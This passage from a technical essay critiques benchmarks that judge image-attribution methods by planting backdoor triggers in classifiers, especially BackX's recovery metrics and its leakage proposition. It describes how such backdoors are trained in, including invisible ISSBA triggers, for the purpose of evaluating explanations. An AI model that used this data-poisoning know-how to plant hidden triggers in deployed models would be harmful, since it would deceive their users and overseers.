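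Before evaluating attributions, Lin and colleagues measured how often each trigger produced its target class and how accurately each network still classified clean images. The networks with eight target classes did worse on both measures. The evaluation only uses images on which the trigger worked, so a less reliable trigger leaves fewer images. Lin and colleagues drew 100 test images, but with randomly placed triggers that differ in shape, all of VGG-16's recovery results are multiples of 1/4, and all of ResNet-50's are multiples of 1/7 to within rounding. Those results may therefore be based on as few as four and seven images, respectively.

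### Overlap, labels and pixels

An attribution map has no sharp boundary, so Lin and colleagues first convert it into a region. They run an edge detector on the map and draw the smallest rectangle that contains all the edges it finds. They then apply three metrics to this box:

- Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area that the box shares with the trigger by the total area that the two cover. Higher is better.
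- The recovering rate is the share of images that return to their true label when the pixels inside the box are replaced with those of the clean photograph. Higher is better.
- The recovering difference is the number of pixels that still differ from the clean photograph after the same replacement, divided by the number of non-zero pixels in that photograph. Lower is better.

IoU involves no restoration. The recovering rate measures whether the original label is restored, and the recovering difference measures whether the original image is. Lin and colleagues also record each attribution's computation time, which ranged from a fraction of a second to more than 75 seconds.

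Neither recovery metric penalises a box for being too large. A box around the whole image would restore the clean photograph and get the best possible result on both. IoU does penalise oversized boxes. If a box of 50 by 50 pixels surrounds a trigger of 20 by 20, restoring the box removes the whole trigger, but the IoU is only 400/2,500 = 0.16.

On ResNet-50 with the smallest square trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an IoU of only 0.16 but a recovering rate of 100%. The reverse can also happen. On AlexNet with textured triggers in the corner, Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than LIME (0.45 against 0.37), but restoring its boxes recovered the true label for only 18% of images, compared with 100% for LIME. A box can overlap well with a trigger and still leave enough of it uncovered to cause the misclassification.

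The recovering difference is harder to interpret, because its worst possible value depends on the size of the trigger. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for these networks, the smallest square trigger covers 0.8% of the image and the largest covers 7.2%. A method that found half of every trigger would leave about 0.4% of the image's pixels unrestored with the smallest square and 3.6% with the largest. Lin and colleagues found that the recovering difference rose with trigger size and concluded that attribution methods are not effective at detecting large triggers. Some of that rise would have occurred even if the methods had found the same share of every trigger. Dividing by the area of the trigger instead of the image would have avoided this problem.

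The recovering rate has a different weakness because it only measures whether the label changed. In one case on AlexNet, the attribution found almost all of a small trigger, but the few pixels it missed were enough to keep the network on the target class. This image counts as a failure, the same as if the attribution had missed the trigger entirely. The box adds another source of error because one stray edge on the far side of the image can stretch it across the whole picture. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a single box cannot handle several triggers at once.

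*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* reports that models also respond to patterns other than the planted trigger, which makes the trigger an unreliable reference. To address this, it proposes a training method that repeatedly searches for the most effective pattern that differs from the trigger, then reduces the model's response to it.

### The five steps of BackX

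BackX replaces the box with the kind of mask that removal benchmarks use. Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Take an ordinary model and retrain it on a training set in which some of the images have a trigger and the target label.
2. Run the retrained model on each test image, once without the trigger and once with it.
3. Apply the attribution method to the marked image, asking it to explain the score for the target class.
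4. Make a mask of the top-ranked k% of pixels and replace these pixels with those of the clean image.
5. Run the model on the result and measure how far the prediction has returned to normal.

The trigger's rank depends on the class chosen in the third step. The trigger raises the score for the target class, so it should rank at the top of an attribution for that class. In an attribution for the true class, it counts as evidence against that class, so it may get a negative score and rank at the bottom.

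The fourth step produces a recovered image, x̂. If S is the mask, then

x̂ = x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + x ⊙ S

Suppose a trigger pixel is white, with a value of 1, and the same pixel in the clean image has a value of 0.2. In the recovered image, the pixel has a value of 0.2 if the mask includes it and 1 otherwise. If an attribution ranks the dog's head highly, the head's pixels take up places in the mask that trigger pixels could have filled, but including them doesn't damage the image.

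The k% limit makes every attribution method restore the same number of pixels, so a method cannot improve its score by highlighting everything, as it could with Lin and colleagues' recovering rate. If the mask is large enough to hold the whole trigger, a perfect attribution turns x̃ back into x, so the best possible result is the model's output for the clean image, which is already known from the second step. Removal tests on deep networks usually have no known best result for comparison.

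Yang and colleagues use two kinds of trigger. One is a watermark, a fixed pattern that they blend into the image:

v⁽ᵅ⁾ = α × v + (1 − α) × x ⊙ S*

The number α sets how visible the watermark is. With the white trigger pixel and the clean value of 0.2, α = 1 gives 1, and α = 0.25 gives 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.4. A fainter watermark keeps the marked image closer to an ordinary photograph. Yang and colleagues also intend the watermark to make the model respond to the trigger region alone, though the trigger may not control the model completely.

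The other kind of trigger comes from ISSBA, a published backdoor attack that generates a different, invisible alteration for each image. It tests whether an attribution method can find a cause that people cannot see and that has no fixed appearance. But if an alteration changes every pixel slightly, no particular region is the right answer. Any mask of 10% of the pixels contains 10% of the trigger, so methods can be compared only through the model's output.

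### Measuring the recovery

The attack success rate, one of BackX's three main metrics, is the share of images that the model assigns to the target class. On marked images it should be close to 100%, since otherwise the trigger does not work and there is nothing to explain. After the recovery step, a lower rate means a better attribution.

The attack success rate usually falls as the recovering rate rises, but the two do not have to add up to 100%. Suppose that out of 100 recovered images, the model still classifies 30 as "ship", gives 60 their true label and assigns ten to some third class. The attack success rate is 30%, but Lin and colleagues' recovering rate is only 60%, because the ten images in the third class count towards neither.

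Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that the mask contains. Take an image of 100 pixels with a trigger of ten, and a mask of ten pixels that includes seven from the trigger:

trigger recall = 7/10 = 0.7

A random mask of this size would contain one trigger pixel on average, for a recall of 0.1. Recall rises automatically with mask size and reaches 1 when the mask covers the whole image, so methods can only be compared meaningfully at the same k. In this example, the mask and trigger together cover 13 pixels, so IoU is 7/13, or 0.54.

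Recall compares the mask with the trigger and does not use the model's output. The fractional logit change does. A logit is a model's raw score for a class, before the model converts the scores into probabilities. For the target class, the metric is the share of the trigger's effect that remains after recovery. For the true class, it is the share of the lost score that has come back. The same example might give these values:

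| Class | Clean image | Marked image | Recovered image | Fractional logit change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 11 | 3 | (3 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.2 |
| True | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | (7.6 − 2)/(9 − 2) = 0.8 |

The trigger raised the target's logit by 10, and 2 points of that increase remain. It lowered the true class's logit by 7, and 5.6 points have returned. A low value is good for the target class and a high value is good for the true class, so a combined score first subtracts the target's value from 1:

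(1 − 0.2)² + 0.8² = 0.64 + 0.64 = 1.28

The highest possible combined score is 2, for complete suppression of the target class and complete restoration of the true one.

On the recovered image, the true class has clearly the highest logit, so the attack has failed and the label is correct. Both label-based metrics would treat this image as fully recovered, although the logits show that a fifth of the trigger's effect on the target class remains. A logit-based metric could also give partial credit to the attribution that found nearly all of the trigger on AlexNet.

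Recall can also differ from the change in the logits. The mask covered 70% of the trigger but removed 80% of its effect on the target class, which is possible because the pixels of a trigger need not contribute equally. If the model relied on only five of the ten pixels, a mask covering those five would restore the original prediction with a recall of 0.5. An attribution should not lose credit for leaving out pixels the model does not use, so recall is most useful alongside measures based on the model's output.

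The fractions are unreliable when the trigger changes either logit only slightly, because that change is the denominator. If the trigger had lowered the true class's logit only from 9 to 8.9, the denominator would be 0.1, and a tiny fluctuation in the recovered image could make the fraction very large or negative.

### Why both classes count

Checking that the model no longer predicts the target class is not enough, because a partly restored trigger can push the model towards a third class. The true class's logit can also recover without becoming the highest. The next table compares four possible recovered images, using the clean and marked logits from the example. Image A is the one already described.

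| Recovered image | Target logit | True-class logit | Highest other logit | Model's answer | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 7.6 | 4 | True class | 1.28 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | A third class | 0.66 |
| C | 10 | 9 | 4 | Target class | 1.01 |
| D | 5 | 6.2 | 4 | True class | 0.72 |

Images A and B have the same target logit, so they would score equally on a test that measured only suppression, even though the model has swapped one wrong answer for another in B. Image C would get a perfect score on a test that measured only restoration, because its true-class score has fully recovered, but the model still gives the planted answer. Scoring both classes reveals both failures.

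Recovery also has an advantage over removal tests that track only the falling score for "ship". It can show whether the image has become recognisable as a dog again, because the model's output for the clean photograph is available for comparison.

However, adding the two squares rewards one large success more than two moderate ones, so image C scores higher than D even though the model classifies D correctly and C incorrectly. Without the squares, C would score 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and D would score 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so D would rank higher. Such uneven recoveries may be rare in practice, since restoring a trigger pixel will often lower one logit and raise the other. Even so, the combined score is easier to trust when it is consistent with the attack success rate.

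### Four criteria for a benchmark

Yang and colleagues argue for BackX by comparing it with other benchmarks on four criteria.

ROAR fails the criterion that the model should not change. BackX also retrains a model, but it does so before computing any attributions, then uses the same retrained model for the predictions, attributions and final scores. BackX therefore meets the criterion as Yang and colleagues define it, but it evaluates attributions on a model made for the test rather than on the one a developer wants to explain.

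The distribution of the inputs should also stay the same, and grey patches are often criticised for changing it. BackX trains its model on both clean and marked images, so both are in the training distribution. A partly recovered image may be neither clean nor fully marked. In the 100-pixel example, it contains three of the ten trigger pixels, while the training set had only whole triggers. This changes the distribution much less than painting half of a photograph grey, but it is still a change.

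Attributions should be verifiable, meaning that the benchmark can supply a correct answer for comparison. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a model that separates two classes by a straight line. The shortest path from a data point to the line has a horizontal and a vertical part, which they treat as the true attributions of the two features. This path runs in the direction of the model's weights, so the illustration assumes that a feature's weight, rather than its weight times its value, is the right measure of its importance. BackX avoids this difficulty because it tests only whether the top-ranked pixels undo the planted prediction, without specifying how much credit each pixel should get.

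The metric should be sensitive, meaning that a wrong attribution gets a different score from the correct one. Suppose the true attributions of two features are 3 and 4, and a method returns 4 and 3. A metric that computes the area of the right-angled triangle whose legs are the two attributions gives 6 for both the correct and the wrong answer. Summing the absolute differences from the true attributions gives 0 for the correct answer and 2 for the wrong one.

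Yang and colleagues describe the criteria as basic properties that people can check by observation. They do not claim that the list is complete, and they doubt that any list could guarantee that a benchmark is reliable.

### How the benchmarks score

In the first version of their paper, from May 2024, Yang and colleagues give each benchmark 1 point for each criterion it fulfills strongly, 0.5 for each it fulfills weakly and 0 for the rest, up to a maximum of 4.

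| Benchmarks | Main objection by Yang and colleagues | Score |
|---|---|---|
| MoRF, LeRF, insertion, deletion | The altered images differ from the training data | 2 |
| ROAR, DiffROAR | Retraining changes the model | 2 |
| ROAD, DiffID | The input distribution still shifts | 2.5 |
| Sensitivity-n, SENSMAX, INFD | No attribution method can meet their targets in practice | 3 |
| Randomising the model or the training labels | Randomisation changes the model | 2 |
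| Pointing game, DiFull, DiPart | Human annotations give only part of the ground truth | 2.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' triggers | Features outside the trigger may also change the prediction | 2.5 |
| Null Feature, CLEVR-XAI | The link between the reference features and the correct attribution is incomplete | 3 |
| BackX | | 3.5 |

Sensitivity-n, SENSMAX and INFD test how attributions relate to changes in the output when the input is perturbed. Randomisation tests check whether an attribution map changes when researchers scramble the model's parameters or its training labels, as it should if the map depends on what the model has learned. Null Feature uses features from which an optimisation procedure has removed class information. In CLEVR-XAI, a model answers questions about computer-generated scenes in which the position of every object is known. Yang and colleagues criticise this benchmark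 because the objects cast shadows, so evidence about an object can lie outside its outline.

BackX's own designers give it a score of 3.5, which is short of full marks. Under this grading scheme, that score means it fulfils three criteria strongly and one weakly.

Yang and colleagues chose the criteria and assigned all the grades themselves, including the grade for their own benchmark, so the table summarizes their argument and isn't independent evidence for it. Some of the grades are open to dispute. They object that benchmarks with a ground truth measure only how much a highlighted region overlaps with a reference region, and that this makes the metrics less sensitive. This is true of the IoU that Lin and colleagues use, but Lin and colleagues also use recovering rate and recovering difference, which measure the effect of restoring the clean pixels, as BackX does.

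The totals also depend on the choice of criteria. None of the four covers whether a benchmark works on a developer's existing model and images. If a fifth criterion covered this, ROAD would gain a point and tie with BackX at 3.5. Sensitivity-n would reach 4 and rank first, because it can test any trained model, while BackX needs one with a planted trigger.

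## Does recovery prevent the leak?

Recovery should leak little information when the trigger is a small visible patch, because the mask leaves almost no trace in the tested image. This explanation is simpler than the one Yang and colleagues give for BackX, but it doesn't apply when an invisible trigger covers the whole image.

Their argument, in the first version of the paper from May 2024, has three premises and a conclusion:

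1. Removing features puts information about the mask into the tested image, because the fill shows where features are missing.
2. Recovery uses no artificial fill. Every restored pixel comes from the clean photograph.
3. Clean pixels contain no information about the target class, since a photograph of a dog has nothing to do with the planted answer "ship".
4. Leakage is therefore negligible.

The experiments by Rong and colleagues support the first premise for constant fills, and the second is true by construction. The third is harder to use because leakage comes from the shape of the mask, not from pixel values, so harmless pixel values do not prevent it. For example, the middle-column explainer chose between two pixels that are always black, yet its choice revealed which side the bar was on. The argument therefore needs a reason why the shape of the mask does not show in the recovered image.

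### What the mask leaves behind

The recovery formula provides that reason. Outside the trigger, the marked image x̃ and the clean image x are identical, so replacing one pixel with the other changes nothing. For an opaque trigger, the formula simplifies to

x̂ = x + (v − x) ⊙ S* ⊙ (1 − S)

Here S* marks the trigger's pixels, v contains their values and S is the mask. The product S* ⊙ (1 − S) is one only at trigger pixels that the mask missed. The recovered image equals the clean photograph everywhere else, even if the mask includes pixels outside the trigger.

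A row of five pixels has the clean values 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.3, and a white trigger covers the last two. Two masks include the fourth pixel, but each includes a different background pixel. The last row of the table replaces the white trigger with a faint one that adds 0.01 to every pixel.

| Test | Mask on pixels 1 and 4 | Mask on pixels 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal with black fill, white trigger | 0, 0.5, 0.4, 0, 1 | 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0, 1 |
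| Recovery, white trigger | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 1 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.7, 1 |
| Recovery, faint alteration everywhere | 0.20, 0.51, 0.41, 0.70, 0.31 | 0.21, 0.50, 0.41, 0.70, 0.31 |

With black fill, the two masks produce different images, but recovery from the white trigger produces the same image for both, so no model, retrained or not, could identify which mask was used.

A 100-pixel image has about 17 trillion possible ten-pixel masks, so greying can turn one photograph into nearly as many different images. If the trigger also has ten pixels, recovery can produce at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 images from that photograph, one for each set of trigger pixels that the mask might contain. That is still enough to encode ten classes, so leakage remains possible. But for leakage to occur, the attribution method would have to find systematically different parts of the same trigger in images of dogs, cats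 and aeroplanes.

Recovery returns the marked image if the mask misses the trigger entirely and the clean photograph if the mask covers it, so the mask leaves no trace in either case. Under ROAR, however, a perfect attribution can leave the most revealing outline.

Restoring clean pixels also prevents a failure that can affect a fixed model. Half of the networks that Lin and colleagues trained respond to a grey square. If a removal test painted the masked pixels the same grey, a perfect mask would leave the trigger unchanged and fail the test. In the networks that respond to the square at any position, a wrong mask that happened to form a grey block could add a second trigger. Restoring the clean pixels removes the square, whatever its colour.

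An invisible trigger that alters every pixel takes away most of this protection. If δ is the alteration, then

x̂ = x + δ ⊙ (1 − S)

Every pixel outside the mask now keeps its small change and every pixel inside loses it, so the recovered image contains the mask's whole outline, as the last row of the table shows. People cannot see the outline, but the model learned in training to respond to this kind of alteration, so it may affect the model's output.

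Yang and colleagues report that random attributions easily recover invisible triggers on large images. This may be because scattered restored pixels break up the alteration across the whole image, while a compact mask of the same size leaves most of it intact. The mask's shape would then change the score without revealing any class, much as it did with the random rectangles on bird photographs.

### A condition missing from Proposition 2

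Yang and colleagues put their leakage argument into mathematical form in Proposition 2. If the mask has little information about the class c, so that I(S;c) is small, they infer that

I(x̂;c) ≈ I(c;x̂|S)

The left side is the evaluation outcome. The right side is the feature information. The identity of Rong and colleagues, applied to the recovered image, shows what the inference leaves out:

I(x̂;c) = I(c;x̂|S) + I(S;c) − I(c;S|x̂)

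A small I(S;c) removes the middle term on the right. The last term, the mitigator, must also be small, but a small I(S;c) does not guarantee this.

For a counterexample, let x̂ and S be independent fair bits, and let c be their exclusive-or (1 if they differ, 0 if they match). As with the two matching pixels earlier, neither bit alone gives any information about c, but together they determine it. So I(S;c) = 0 and the proposition's condition holds exactly, while I(x̂;c) = 0 and I(c;x̂|S) = 1 bit. According to the proposition, the last two quantities should be nearly equal, but they differ by 1 bit, the largest possible gap for a class with two values. The mitigator, I(c;S|x̂), is also 1 bit and accounts for the whole gap.

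Coin flips are an artificial case, but the nine-pixel images produce the same problem in an actual recovery test. Suppose the clean image is entirely black. A white bar on the left is the trigger for one target class, and a bar on the right is the trigger for another. Restoring clean pixels then means painting them black, so the earlier results for black fill are also the results for recovery:

| How often the mask finds the trigger | Mask information, I(S;c) | Feature information, I(c;x̂|S) | Outcome, I(x̂;c) |
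|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A small I(S;c) is neither sufficient nor necessary for the approximation to hold. The guessing mask meets the proposition's condition, but the two sides of the approximation differ by half a bit. The perfect mask violates the condition as badly as possible, yet both sides are 0.

The practical damage is limited, because the mitigator cannot be negative. It follows that

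I(x̂;c) ≤ I(c;x̂|S) + I(S;c)

If the mask has little information about the class, the outcome cannot exceed the feature information by much. Leakage, as Rong and colleagues define it, is such an excess, so the premise of Proposition 2 rules out significant leakage. But the premise does not show that the benchmark measures feature information, because the outcome can still be lower, as in the row for the guessing mask.

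Two extra conditions would make the approximation valid. One is that x̂ determines S. Then H(S|x̂) = 0, the mitigator is zero, and the two sides differ only by I(S;c). The same condition makes removal with a constant fill leak so badly. It is harmless here only because the proposition assumes that the mask carries no information about c.

The other condition, which underlies ROAD's fill, is that the image and the mask are independent given the class and nearly independent overall. The mask information and the mitigator then nearly cancel. If I(S;c) is already small, independence given the class is enough, because it keeps the mitigator from exceeding I(S;c).

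Real masks will usually fail ROAD's condition, because the attribution method computes the mask from the marked image, and the recovered image contains nearly all of the same pixels. If a mask follows the dog's outline, both the mask and the recovered image depend on where the dog is.

The requirement that a reader can work out S can be met in realistic settings. Suppose an opaque trigger always occupies the same place and the attribution method is deterministic. Stamping the trigger onto the recovered image reproduces the marked image exactly, and running the attribution method on that image reproduces the mask, so the mitigator is zero and Proposition 2 holds. This reconstruction requires the original model and the attribution method, which a newly trained classifier is unlikely to learn to imitate. But mutual information allows for an ideal reader with unlimited knowledge, so a low mitigator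 is not evidence that the mask is visible in any ordinary sense.

### Which class the information is about

The argument now depends on whether I(S;c) is small, which depends on what c stands for. Yang and colleagues use one target class per data set. If c is the target class, it has the same value, such as "ship", for every tested image. A constant has no uncertainty, so H(c) = 0 and every term in the identity is zero. The premise that clean pixels contain no information about the target class is then true, but only because c is constant.

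Proposition 2 reduces to 0 = 0 in this case, so it shows no advantage of recovery over removal. Painting the same masks grey on the same marked images would also leave zero bits of information about the target class. A fixed model could still respond to the grey shapes, and such errors could change the ranking of attribution methods, but this information measure would not include them.

The target class varies if a benchmark uses several, as Lin and colleagues did in the networks with eight target classes each. If each class has a trigger with its own shape, a perfect mask reproduces that shape and identifies the class. With eight equally common targets, the mask information is 3 bits, which is substantial. Recovery still prevents the leak because, with a perfect mask, it restores the trigger's pixels exactly and leaves a clean photograph with no trace of the trigger. Greying those pixels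 would leave a silhouette that a retrained model could use to identify the target.

The other information that could leak is the photograph's true class, since BackX also measures how far that class's score recovers. The clean pixels contain information about this class by design, but the mask may reveal it too. Suppose a poor attribution misses the square in the corner and highlights the animal's head. Its masks will tend to have different shapes for dogs and birds, so a classifier could learn something about the animal from the masks alone. Masks from a good attribution that always marks the same corner don't reveal anything about the animal.

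If a reader can reconstruct the mask by stamping the trigger again, the identity would count all of the poor attribution's mask information as leakage. Yet the recovered image shows the complete dog, and would be the same if the mask had marked the tail instead of the head. The identity counts what the mask and the photograph both reveal about the class, even though none of that information reached the photograph through the mask. For recovery, it is more useful to ask whether a different mask would have changed the tested image. With a local trigger, a different mask would change the image only if it contained different trigger pixels.

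### Half-restored triggers

Yang and colleagues argue in Proposition 1 that recovery causes little distribution shift, assuming the trigger is small. The argument is good if shift is measured by the number of pixels changed. A recovered image differs from the clean image only in the trigger pixels that the mask missed, and from the marked image only in the trigger pixels that recovery restored. It therefore differs from at least one of the two in at most half of the trigger's pixels.

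In a 224 by 224 pixel image, recovering half of the square trigger changes 200 pixels for the smallest square that Lin and colleagues used and 1,800 for the largest. ROAR replaces about 5,000 pixels at its first removal level and about 45,000 at its last. The model has also been trained on both extremes of recovery, the clean photograph and the photograph with the whole trigger, but on only one extreme of removal, the untouched image.

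But a few pixels can have a large effect on the model. A successful trigger changes the answer from "dog" to "ship", however few pixels it covers. Training made the model unusually sensitive to the pixels that recovery alters. An image with half a white square may therefore be close to the training images in pixel values but far from them in the network's internal representation.

Half-restored triggers may never occur in the training set, in which case nothing in the training determines how the model responds to them. Suppose three models have all learned the same trigger of ten pixels. Each gives the target class a score of 1 on the clean image and 11 on the marked one. The table shows how much of the trigger's effect remains after partial recovery:

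| How the model responds to the trigger | 3 of 10 pixels restored | 9 of 10 pixels restored |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of trigger pixels | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Only if all ten are present | 0 | 0 |
| If at least one is present | 1 | 1 |

An attribution that finds three pixels looks fairly poor on the first model, perfect on the second and worthless on the third. The three models give identical outputs on clean and marked images, so those images could not distinguish them. Each score is accurate for its own model. For example, restoring any three pixels does undo the second model's answer. But most real attributions are only partly correct, and the score for a partly correct attribution may depend on an accident of training.

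Averaging over many networks, as Lin and colleagues did with 36, reduces the effect of such accidents. Researchers could also add half-restored triggers to the training set, but they would have to choose how to label them. If they label half a trigger "ship", the model learns to tolerate missing pixels. If they label it "dog", an attribution that finds half the trigger receives the full score. Either choice would affect how well each attribution method scores.

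Yang and colleagues concede that some distribution shift remains. It cannot raise the score of a completely wrong attribution, because a mask that misses a local trigger recovers nothing. The shift can distort only the scores of masks that contain part of the trigger.

### Removal with an exact fill

Recovery looks like the opposite of removal, but the two tests perform the same operation. For any fill u, the tested image is

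x̃ ⊙ (1 − S) + u ⊙ S

The operation is removal as in ROAR if u is a constant grey, ROAD if u is an estimate from neighbouring pixels plus some noise, and recovery if u is the clean image x. BackX therefore removes the most relevant features first and fills the gaps with the values that were there before the trigger.

This makes it possible to separate three differences between BackX and ROAR that the leakage argument tends to combine.

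BackX keeps the model fixed once the test begins, so the model cannot learn what the masks reveal. The deletion metric, AOPC and ROAD have the same advantage without needing a trigger.

The clean fill hides the part of the mask outside the trigger, and it cannot create maze patterns or grey silhouettes. This is the advantage of recovery that the third premise was supposed to explain. The advantage would largely remain after retraining, because the restored background pixels are identical to the ones they replace.

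Restoring the original pixels exactly avoids a problem with ROAD, which estimates removed pixels from their neighbours. Suppose the trigger is a white square and the attribution mask covers all but its outermost ring of pixels. The neighbours are all white, so ROAD fills the square with white again, apart from the added noise. The model then receives nearly the whole square, even though the mask covered most of it. Recovery would leave only a thin white frame around the original content.

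Because the trigger is known, the test has a correct answer to compare attributions against. This alone does not prevent leakage, since even perfect masks leaked information when the masked area was painted grey. But a known trigger also makes a clean version of the input available, and a small trigger confines the mask's trace to a small area.

BackX differs from ROAR in all three ways, so comparing their rankings could not show which difference mattered. A more controlled experiment would use one model with a planted trigger and one set of masks, and change only the fill, from grey to ROAD's estimate to clean pixels. Repeating each condition with a retrained model would separate the effect of the fill from the effect of keeping the model fixed. If the attribution methods ranked in the same order with ROAD's fill as with clean pixels, an exact fill would matter little in practice. Researchers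 could then use ROAD with more confidence on ordinary images, where exact fills do not exist.

An ordinary photograph of a dog has no clean counterpart, meaning a picture that lacks the features that made the model answer "dog" but is otherwise identical. An image generator can supply only a plausible substitute, which may contain the same evidence, such as the snow behind a husky. Exact pairs do occur without planted triggers, for instance when someone edits one word in a sentence or retouches part of a photograph. The recovery formula works for these pairs too, but it can only test which of the known changes altered the prediction. It cannot show why the model gave its answer to the original input.

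### Measuring the leak directly

The argument from the formula limits what a mask can leave behind, but real masks might still reveal something within that limit. Rong and colleagues' removal experiments can be adapted to test whether they do.

A mask-only classifier would predict the true class of marked images from the masks that an attribution method computes on them. On CIFAR-10, with one target class whose photographs are left out of the test, guessing would be right one time in nine. Accuracy well above that would show that the masks contain information about the class, but it would not show a leak, because the recovered images might not reveal the masks.

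A network that labels each pixel as restored or original would test that second step. The masks should be random, as in the removal experiment, because the network could otherwise predict a real mask from the photograph's content. If a local trigger covers a tenth of the image and half of all pixels are restored, the network should mislabel at least about 45% of the pixels, because it can do no better than chance outside the trigger. With grey fill, it should mislabel almost none. An invisible trigger guarantees no such minimum error, so the test is most useful for that kind of trigger.

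Training a new classifier on the recovered images would measure the outcome directly, but high accuracy would be easy to misread. A recovered image is an almost complete photograph, so the classifier could do well without any information from the mask. A suitable control would be to recover each photograph using a mask that the same attribution method computed for a different, randomly chosen photograph. If the trigger is always in the same position, these swapped masks restore as much of it on average as the original masks do, but they are unrelated to the class of the photograph they are applied to. Higher accuracy with the original masks than with the swapped ones would be evidence that the masks leak class information into the images.

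Yang and colleagues base their claim about leakage on Proposition 2, not on a trained classifier of this kind. For small visible triggers, the recovery formula makes a large leak unlikely even without such a test. For invisible triggers, neither the formula nor the proposition can show that the outline has no effect on the model's output, so the claim needs an experiment.

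## Does a planted trigger give the correct attribution?

Recovery tests treat the trigger as the correct answer. This is justified only if all of the trigger's pixels, and no others, cause the target prediction. If the network doesn't use half of the trigger, an attribution that omits that half is correct but has lower trigger recall. If the network also relies on pixels outside the trigger, a correct attribution will highlight them too, which leaves less room in its mask for the trigger.

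### What the accuracy figures show

Yang and colleagues check how often each BackX network gives marked images the target label and how accurately it still classifies clean images. The first version of their paper reports both figures for triggers that range from faint to opaque, with a tenth of the training images marked.

| Data set | Marked images given the target label, ordinary network | Same, network with trigger | Clean accuracy, ordinary network | Same, network with trigger |
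|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.8% | 99.3–100% | 94.3% | 92.8–93.7% |
| GTSRB | 0.1% | 99.2–100% | 97.3% | 96.5–97.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.0% | 98.7–100% | 72.4% | 71.3–71.7% |

A network trained without the trigger almost never gives the target label to an image marked with it, so the trigger doesn't resemble the target class. A network trained with the trigger gives nearly every marked image that label and still classifies clean images almost as well. A marked image and its clean counterpart differ only in the trigger's pixels, so those pixels must account for the change in prediction. This is strong evidence that the trigger as a whole is sufficient for the target prediction.

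A network that uses only one corner of a white square trigger would reach a 100% attack success rate, and so would a network that requires the whole square. A 100% rate is therefore not evidence that the network uses every pixel of the trigger.

The success rate also depends on the share of training images that carry the trigger. The trigger worked on 74.5% of marked test images when one in 1,000 traffic-sign training images carried it, and on 99.7% when one in 200 did.

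It is harder to establish that the trigger's pixels are the only cause. Suppose a network detects a white square by subtracting the average brightness of the ring of pixels around it from the average brightness inside it. The result is 1 − 0 = 1 on a black background, but 1 − 1 = 0 on a white background, where the square has no effect. The target score therefore depends on the dark ring, and an attribution that highlights the ring describes this network correctly. But the ring is the same in the clean and marked photographs, so restoring it changes nothing, and a recovery test gives no credit for highlighting it.

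Yang and colleagues argue that their watermark is placed over different content in each image, which acts as data augmentation and makes the network respond to the trigger alone. This should reduce any dependence on the photograph's content, but it is less likely to remove a dependence on contrast at the trigger's edges. The accuracy figures cannot distinguish the two kinds of dependence.

### When part of the trigger is enough

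Take the earlier image of 100 pixels with a trigger of ten, and suppose the network answers "ship" whenever at least four trigger pixels are present. Each mask has ten places. The table shows what happens when it contains different numbers of trigger pixels and fills its other places with background:

| Trigger pixels in the mask | Trigger pixels left after recovery | Network's answer | Trigger recall | Attack success rate |
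|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | Ship | 0.4 | 100% |
| 6 | 4 | Ship | 0.6 | 100% |
| 7 | 3 | Dog | 0.7 | 0% |
| 10 | 0 | Dog | 1 | 0% |

Three of these masks could be considered correct. The mask with four trigger pixels contains enough of them to produce the answer "ship". The mask with seven contains the fewest pixels that must be restored to bring back "dog". The mask with all ten treats the trigger pixels equally, as a Shapley calculation would, because they are interchangeable.

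The trigger recall of these masks is 0.4, 0.7 and 1, although each mask is a faithful answer to a different question. The attack success rate is an improvement because it is equally good for the masks with seven and ten pixels, but the mask with four pixels fails. That mask would do well on the sufficiency test for text, which keeps only the selected features. Recovery therefore relies on its own definition of importance, in which a feature set is important if replacing it undoes the prediction.

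Redundancy in the trigger can also expose a real weakness in attribution methods. When all ten pixels are present, a small change to any one of them has no effect because the other nine remain. The plain gradient is therefore zero over the whole trigger, as it is on the flat part of the function that Sundararajan and colleagues used to motivate Integrated Gradients. Covering one pixel at a time would also leave the output unchanged. Both methods are correct that no single pixel matters, but neither explains why the network classified the image as "ship".

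Real networks seem to respond to fragments of a trigger. In the AlexNet case from Lin and colleagues, for example, a few leftover trigger pixels preserved the target class. Yang and colleagues found that making a trigger more visible did not make attribution methods better at locating it. They suggest that a clear trigger is so easy to learn that the network needs little fine adjustment. If so, one possible reading is that the network might rely on only a few of the trigger's pixels, and some of the low recall would then reflect correct attribution.

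Researchers know where the trigger is, so they could test this directly by restoring subsets of its pixels and recording how many it takes to undo the target prediction. A ten-pixel trigger has only 1,024 subsets, so they could try them all. For a square of 400 pixels, they could try a random sample of subsets at each size. They would then interpret a recall of 0.7 very differently for a network that needs seven pixels restored than for one that needs all ten.

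### Patterns that nobody planted

The objection in *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* that networks also respond to unplanted patterns is based on a search for them. The researchers planted a 3-by-3-pixel white square, then ran 1,000 searches for patterns that would make the network give the target label. On CIFAR-10, with the square in a corner, all 1,000 searches found an effective pattern, but only 42% of the patterns overlapped substantially with the square. Many were far from the square and worked better than it did.

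Other patterns can also change the prediction, but a marked image normally contains none of them, so the square is still what changed the prediction and remains the correct answer. The results are more worrying for what they suggest the network has learned. It may respond to bright patches in general, which also occur in photographs, or to one part of the square. The paper gives the second case as an example of how a correct attribution could get a low overlap score.

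The researchers also repeated the evaluation, replacing the planted triggers with some of the patterns they had found. On traffic signs, LIME's average rank among seven methods worsened from 1.25 to 3.00, while that of feature ablation, which alters groups of pixels together, improved from 2.75 to 1.33. The researchers take this as evidence that trigger-based evaluation is unreliable. But finding a scattered pattern is a different task from finding a compact square, so the rankings could differ even if both evaluations were accurate.

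The paper's remedy is a form of min-max training. Each round has two steps:

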